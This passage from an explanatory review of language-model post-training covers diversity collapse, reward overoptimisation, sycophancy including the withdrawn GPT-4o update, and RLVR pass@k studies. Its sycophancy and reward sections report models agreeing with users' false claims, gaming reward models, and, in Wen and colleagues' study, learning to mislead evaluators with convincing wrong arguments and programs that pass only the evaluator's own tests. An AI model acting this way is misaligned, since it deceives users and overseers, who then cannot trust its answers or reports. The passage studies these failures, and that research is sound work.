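Here r_true is the answer's actual usefulness, and π₀(y|x), the probability a base model assigns to the answer, measures how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters give typical answers extra credit.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07. With an α of 0.57, an answer with 2.7 times the per-token probability of another would be rated more helpful in about 64% of comparisons.

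Putting the biased reward into the exact solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The power γ matters most when several answers are equally good. Suppose that before tuning, a model tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without the bias, γ is 1 and tuning leaves those probabilities unchanged. If γ is 2, the first joke's probability rises to 69%, and if γ is 5, to 88%. Tuning therefore favours the more typical of two equally good answers, and a small β strengthens this effect.

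The evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so inserting 0.57 directly would exaggerate the effect for long answers. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. One may be more probable because it is clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to find it more helpful.

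One proposed remedy needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A collapsed model tends to answer a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but its most typical answer to the longer request is a spread of jokes, which may come closer to the variety the model learned in pretraining.

The researchers checked this by asking models to name US states. When asked directly, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. The researchers also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

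In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Zhang and colleagues also report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and larger gains for more capable models. These results suggest that tuning hides much of a model's variety without erasing it. They don't show that typicality bias caused the loss, because the same prompt could bring back variety that some other part of training had suppressed.

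### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The formulas above concern preference tuning, but a released model has usually been through SFT first. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions and the training data. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. The versions belong to three lineages that start from one base model:

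- **Think** received SFT on about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning, written by two other models (its "teachers"), then DPO and RL.
- **Instruct** went through the same three stages, but its SFT answers came from more sources and omitted the reasoning.
- **RL-Zero** is a group of six models trained with RL directly from the base model.

For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers, removed any written-out reasoning and used a separate model to turn each final answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over the 120 pairs of vectors, so it is 0 if all 16 answers have the same vector. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

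| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both lineages that used it, so preference tuning only partly explains the narrow answers. DPO's effect seems to depend on how much variety remains after SFT. It removed little from Think, which had already narrowed sharply, and much more from Instruct.

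The answers became more alike in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains. Averaged over all tasks, sets of 16 answers scored about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned models scored 1.3.

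RL-Zero kept most of its diversity partly because training had improved it less. Its models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A language-model judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. Diversity also depended on the reward. The version trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and one trained on programming kept 88%.

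Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different paths of Think and Instruct mainly to their training data, arguing that two teachers give a model a narrow range of answers to imitate. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT. The 38% loss is what remained after this second round of training had restored some of what the first removed. That recovery could come from the broader data, from retraining a collapsed model, or from both. A cleaner test would train two copies of the base model, one on each dataset.

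The Think and Instruct lineages also ended with similar diversity, so broader data seems to have a limited effect. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, both final models had diversity scores of about 0.09, down from 0.41 in the base model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's loss on PRISM to its two teachers, but Instruct lost just as much with more varied sources. They acknowledge that better data may only delay the narrowing.

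They also tested whether Think's reasoning before it answers caused the collapse in diversity, by making the model answer directly. They conclude that this restored no diversity and that the collapse lies in the model's weights, but diversity did rise on some tasks. On Reddit summaries, the final Think model's diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose on both sets of news articles. Summary quality fell sharply on at least one of those sets, so some of the added variety probably came from poor summaries.

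On most other tasks the change was small. But this tested only one way of changing how the model answers, so it doesn't support their broader claim that changes made after training can't fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues' prompts recovered a good deal of variety in other models.

### Wrong answers and different right ones

A model that stops making varied mistakes will look less diverse, even if its correct answers vary as much as before. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 answers and across the correct ones alone, where there were at least two.

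Suppose tuning lowers the diversity of all answers from 0.30 to 0.10, and that of correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08. The total drop is 0.20, and 0.12 of it also appears among correct answers. They would count 60% of the loss as genuine narrowing and put the rest down to the removal of wrong answers. The actual shares varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
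| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| HumanEval | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the apparent loss came from eliminating programs that didn't work. However, the measure may miss some differences between correct programs because it uses a model designed to compare ordinary sentences. The comparison may also be biased on every task. A weaker model will produce two correct answers to fewer problems, mostly easier ones, so the averages for two models may cover different problems.

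When a model's correct answers become less varied, users gain less from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. In a comparison of two models that each got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right, this majority vote added 15 points to the accuracy of the model whose correct answers were twice as diverse as the other's, and 7 points to the other. On GSM8K, voting added 24 points for the base model and only 0.4 for Think, but this is weak evidence because Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

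Voting, which picks the most common answer among a model's samples, made every model worse on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. If the most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the error look more certain.

### When narrowing is an improvement

Developers often want a model to produce a narrower range of outputs. Dierking and colleagues describe narrowing as the intended effect of post-training, which should make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. For example, a user who asks for a working program doesn't benefit from more varied outputs if the additional programs don't work.

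Output can become less varied and still improve, even in creative writing. Think and Instruct each lost 63% of the base model's semantic diversity on story prompts, but GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated their stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. On news summaries, win rates against human-written references rose from 26–48% to 83–95%. Karouzos and colleagues note that a language-model judge may not measure literary quality reliably, but the judge's biases are unlikely to account for all of such large gains.

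Some researchers therefore measure quality-adjusted diversity, which counts variety only among outputs that are good enough to use. Shypula and colleagues did so in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which Karouzos and colleagues cite as evidence that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs.

A tuned model can offer less variety than a base model but more usable choices. In a hypothetical case, a base model writes 12 different stories in 16 attempts, three of them readable, while a tuned model writes six different stories, five of them readable.

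This seems to conflict with the finding that Olmo 3 narrowed even among correct answers, which may be partly because the two results use different measures. The number of usable alternatives in a fixed number of attempts can rise because a model fails less often, whereas the average difference between correct answers doesn't take failures into account. On GSM8K, though, greater reliability didn't make up for the narrowing. About 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and these amounted to 1.7 effectively different answers. The tuned models' correct answers amounted to 1.3 to 1.6, even though Think got around 15 out of 16 right.

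A single user also can't see the full loss of variety, because each person who asks for a story may get a better one without knowing that thousands of others got much the same story. Karouzos and colleagues cite experiments in which people who wrote with tuned models produced less varied content, and people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas.

### Training toward one side of a disagreement

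Narrowing is hardest to justify on questions where people reasonably disagree. Dierking and colleagues studied these questions using CDEval, a set of 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible. Each question has two answers that represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, for instance individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model toward each end of each dimension, and held out all questions about work and family to test whether the effects spread to new topics.

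They then measured which side the model chose by default, whether it could follow either side when instructed, and whether it could recognise which answer matched a described point of view. In the last two tests, a question counts as a success only if the model gets it right for both sides. These are the averages for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
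|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided SFT shifted the model's default completely and almost eliminated steerability. The effects were nearly as strong on work and family questions, which suggests the model had learned a general preference for one side of the value. Most of the steering failures were also recognition failures, which suggests an inability to follow the steering more than a refusal to follow it.

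The last column shows the results after Dierking and colleagues tried to repair the collapsed models with further SFT on questions about which answer expressed a particular view. The models became steerable again, though their default mostly stayed on the trained side. They had evidently not lost the ability completely, but the recovery doesn't prove that losing the ability to recognise views caused the original problem. The recognition questions are worded much like the steering instructions, so some of the benefit may have carried over directly.

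A smaller experiment with US opinion surveys also weakens the causal explanation. After one-sided supervised fine-tuning on political questions, recognition rose from 13% to 33%, but steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

The loss was much smaller when models answered in their own words. A judge rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 fully supported the requested side. When the researchers asked for the side that training had opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the models still generally argued for it. The near-zero multiple-choice score therefore exaggerates the loss a user would notice in an ordinary conversation.

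Preference tuning also produced both effects, but not always together. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default moved almost completely to the trained side at every penalty weight. Its steerability stayed above 80% with a weight of 2 but fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. A model can therefore have a strong default and still follow instructions to take another view.

The pattern for RLHF was less consistent. In free-text answers, steerability fell as training went on, but the runs with the weakest penalty ended up more steerable than some with stronger ones. All of these experiments trained on a single value, whereas developers of commercial assistants combine many goals, so the size of the effects may be quite different in released models.

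### Keeping more than one good answer

A useful remedy should preserve good alternatives without bringing back the bad ones. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of good answers that the starting model seldom gives. If a and b are equally good but a starts out more likely, the exact solution gives them equal probability when b receives a bonus of

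β log[π₀(a|x)/π₀(b|x)]

If a starts at 40%, b starts at 10% and β is 0.05, the bonus is about 0.07. Bad answers get no bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this change increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method depends on the reward correctly identifying good answers, so it can't restore a view that the reward model has been trained to give a low score.

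*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it, so that rare outcomes get more credit each time they appear. Without a KL penalty, the model should learn to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so rewards of 0.55 and 0.45 would give a 55/45 split. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends other divergence measures for RLVR, where success over many attempts often falls as single-attempt accuracy rises. GX-Chen and colleagues' results suggest that developers should work out what target a new divergence implies before relying on it.

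For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Their objective adds a second penalty, with weight w, for departing from those frequencies. At the optimum, the share of each perspective is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−a) · (desired share)^a, where a = w/(w + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce the 98/2 split from the earlier example and the developer wants 50/50. If the two penalties have equal weight, a is one-half and the majority view still appears 88% of the time. To bring the split close to even, the second penalty must be much heavier than the first. The second penalty changes how often each perspective appears but does not change the relative probabilities of the answers within a perspective.

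Their practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to identify prompts that call for several perspectives and another to rate the stance of each answer. In two preliminary tests, it increased the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to the chosen target. To reduce the sampling needed, it compares the target with the mix of views across all relevant prompts. A model could therefore meet a 50/50 target without varying its stance on any question, by taking one side on half of them and the other side on the rest.

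## How models learn to win approval instead of being right

The reward model in preference tuning is a measurable proxy for the judgement the developer cares about. It may mispredict the labellers' choices, and the labellers may choose the worse answer because they miss a mistake in it or like how it reads. In both cases, tuning makes some worse answers more common.

### Reward that rises and then falls

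Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in reward models. Human labels cost too much to collect throughout training, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave their answers.

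The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. Measured from the starting model's average, the gold reward followed

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the curves. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means the gain wears off sooner. This β is not the KL penalty weight, which was zero in most of these experiments.

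In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Samples n | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

The peak is where the slope, α − 2βd, equals zero, so d = α/(2β) = 2.5. Sixteen samples give 79% of the highest gain. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at log d = α/β − 1, by the same calculation.

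Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it held on a run with 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start of training, because it gives an infinite slope at d = 0. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement.

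Random error in the reward model explains only part of this pattern. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for lucky errors. When reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

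### Better reward models and earlier stopping

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times did not improve it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimated how much extra data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

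Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation when the gold model's labels were noise-free and about 95–96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well. Both versions imply steeply diminishing returns; under log M, for example, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a million. These results come from selecting or reweighting sampled answers, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model.

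Stopping training early avoids the decline in the gold score but does not raise its peak. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given distance, which made the reward model look more successful than it was. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. To stop at the right moment, a developer needs a measure of quality other than the reward model, because the proxy score does not show when the gold score peaks.

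Another option is to collect fresh labels as the model changes. Under the reinforcement learning law, dividing the distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final reward. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming the constants stay the same in every round, but they did not test it.

Developers can also train an ensemble of reward models and give less credit to answers on which the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. One reason to expect this is that reward models trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes, and then they may all overrate the same bad answer.

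Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in true quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and related methods. The reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, both fitted those results well. The evidence for overoptimisation is therefore stronger than the evidence for either curve.

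### Length, formatting and confidence

A reward model can learn to favour any feature that tends to accompany the labellers' choices, whether or not it makes an answer good. Length is the best-known example. Gao and colleagues saw tuned models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from the question site StackExchange wrote longer, lower-quality answers.

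In the experiments on DPO and related methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the starting model, relied more on length.

Formatting can mislead a reward model in the same way. Headings and lists make a long answer easier to scan, so labellers may have good reason to like them. But a reward model that gives higher scores for the layout itself will also do so when the answer is only two lines long or its content is false. Public leaderboards based on users' votes can have the same bias.

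People can miss errors in answers that sound confident. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. Raters also approved flawed but confident answers from models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated how much such features affect labellers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the labeller's choice. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

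Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points when the other features were held constant. Labellers favoured truthful answers, but they also favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this match was consistently among the most predictive features. Tuning with a small KL penalty can amplify these modest effects.

### Agreeing with the user

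Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, most often by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants for sycophancy: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

They first asked the assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematics solutions. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Next, they asked factual questions and challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In a third test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Finally, they asked the assistants to analyse famous poems but named the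 wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the error, even though they could identify the real author when asked.

To test whether reward models encourage this, the researchers wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions. They used the reward model from Claude 2's training to compare truthful answers with persuasive ones that agreed with the user. It scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access, so their choices depended on how persuasive each answer was.

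A better reward model would have chosen far fewer sycophantic answers. The researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers chosen by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers first still chose sycophantic answers about 25% of the time, presumably because some prompts had no truthful answer among their samples.

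However, optimisation did not always increase sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to select the best of up to 32 ordinary answers made the response less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or misattribution. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' misattributions more often. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

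### Where sycophancy begins

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced two kinds of sycophancy through 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested one by putting a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question, and the other by objecting after the model had answered.

The study measured how often a model changed its answer and how firmly it held that answer. Suppose a wrong claim reduces the log-odds of the right answer against the suggested one by 1.5. A model whose log-odds started at 1 switches to the suggested answer, while a model that started at 2 does not, though the claim influenced both equally. A tuned model can therefore change its answers less often than its base model because it was more certain to begin with.

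Every base model gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Pretraining therefore seems to teach this deference, which can be sensible when the source knows more. Base models largely kept their answers when the user merely objected. Every tuned version changed its answers more often than its base model did, even when the two had been equally certain. Two of the tuned versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. When the objection named an alternative, most tuned models dropped answers they were confident in nearly as readily as answers they were unsure of, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

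These were fairly old, small models answering multiple-choice questions. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested are older still, so their percentages are not a guide to assistants released in 2026. Different tests also measure different things. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), for instance, examines how tag questions affect 106 models, which is different from testing whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers define sycophancy in practice, and notes that existing work doesn't test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

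### When RLHF makes it worse

The mixed results from Claude 2 make more sense in light of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They derive the condition under which RLHF increases agreement with false claims. Let p be the chance that the starting model agrees with a particular false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting answers, where r is the reward and β is again the KL penalty weight. (Shapira and colleagues write that weight as 1/β.) At the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the chance of agreement changes by

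p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Agreement rises when m₁ is larger than m₀. It barely changes when p is close to 0 or 1, so a model that almost always corrects the user is hard to change.

Whether training makes a model agree more or less often can depend on the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out agreeing half the time, and every correcting answer has a reward of 0.2. Among agreeing answers, 99% have a reward of 0, and the other 1% are unusually charming and have a reward of 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and with a strong penalty of β = 5, agreement falls slightly, to 49%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, the few charming answers become much more likely, and agreement rises to 77%.

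Shapira and colleagues then looked for this tilt in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This explains how the same reward model can reduce sycophancy in one test and increase it in another. The 30–40% figure applies to prompts built around a user's mistake or challenge, not to ordinary conversations.

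The researchers propose subtracting β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever that value is positive. In the example with β = 0.5, the deduction is about 0.61 and returns agreement to 50%. This penalty is the smallest change to the RLHF solution that prevents an increase in agreement, but they have not tried it in training. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, where a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Any such penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

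Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A user with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it, but an independent labeller may not share the mistake.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of rating. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

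OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, the account does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

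The update also passed most of OpenAI's checks. It scored well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. User approval had already influenced the training, so using it again to decide on the release was unlikely to expose a fault in that training. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good.

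### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues examined a less visible failure, in which people approve a wrong answer because they can't tell it's wrong. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, first with SFT and then with RLHF. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question.

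They then asked people to judge 250 outputs from each model before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They could see the model's answer and argument. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

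| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passages, task judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True accuracy barely increased in any of the three cases. With the second reward model, evaluators did worse than random guessing. The last column uses only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were. With 250 outputs per model, a 6-point rise in approval could be due to chance. However, the increases in evaluators' errors were statistically significant in all three cases, though only just for programming.

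Before RLHF, the model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. The model's programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite.

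Automatic checking only partly solves the problem. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used a program to reward any answer that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, to imitate how the students worked. When they instead trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. Automatic checking therefore helps when it covers the whole task, but a weak check is another proxy that a model can exploit. Many requests, such as advice on a personal decision, have no answer to check.

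Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing on errors that arose through ordinary RLHF, although a similar method had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly.

The models were small by current standards. The evaluators worked under time limits and judged answers only as right or wrong. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill, so the results don't show how often such errors would get past an expert with time to check.

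## Whether training on checkable answers adds ability

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can confirm as correct. This avoids much of the trouble with rewarding human approval, and it often raises scores in mathematics and programming by a wide margin. Researchers disagree about why. According to the selection hypothesis, RLVR makes a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already find in some of its attempts. According to the new-ability hypothesis, it also produces solutions that the starting model could not reach. If the selection hypothesis is right, RLVR can at best teach a model to solve on the first attempt what it could already solve within a few hundred, and any further ability has to come from pretraining or from solutions written by someone else.

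### The pass@k test

The usual test compares pass@k for the base and trained models as k grows. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. On each attempt, the base model solves A with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.03. After training, it solves A with probability 0.90 and never solves B.

| Attempts k | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
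| 8 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The trained model is far better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 18 attempts. Researchers call this a crossover and often read it as evidence for selection, because the trained model became more reliable on a problem the base model could already solve and stopped solving the other one.

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective would not cause that loss. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it multiplies the odds of success on every problem by exp(1/β), so at β = 0.2 the chance of solving B would rise from 3% to 82%. In practice, that chance can drop to zero because all problems share one network, and an update that reinforces a solution to A may make correct solutions to B less likely.

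A crossover doesn't rule out new ability either. The benchmark could also include another problem like B, and a problem C that the base model can never solve but the trained model solves 90% of the time. Training would still lower average pass@64 from 0.67 to 0.50, even though the model has learned to solve C.

### Evidence for selection

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the test well known in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of up to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images, and k went up to 256 in most tests and 1,024 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models caught up and usually passed them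 at large k. With enough attempts, the base models also solved nearly every problem the trained models could. SFT on a stronger model's solutions instead raised scores at every k.

A newer model pair shows the same pattern, but more weakly. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without prior supervised fine-tuning. They then sampled 512 answers per problem from the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems, and repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model.

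| Attempts k | 4B base | 4B after RLVR | 8B base | 8B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

An advantage of 8 to 10 points on the first attempt had disappeared by 256 attempts. The remaining differences are too small to show that either base model is ahead.

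Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. They sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. This supports the view that RLVR selects answers the model could already produce, but the test was easy. A problem counted as wrong before RLVR if the model failed it in a single attempt that always took the most probable token, and the original model's average success rate on these problems was already 23.5%. With only 29 problems, the result is also consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 10% of such problems being beyond the original model.

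### Better answers or better presentation

Part of the gain from a short RLVR run may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, rather than from better reasoning. The checking program has to find the final answer in the output, so a model that solves a problem but formats the answer wrongly gets no credit.

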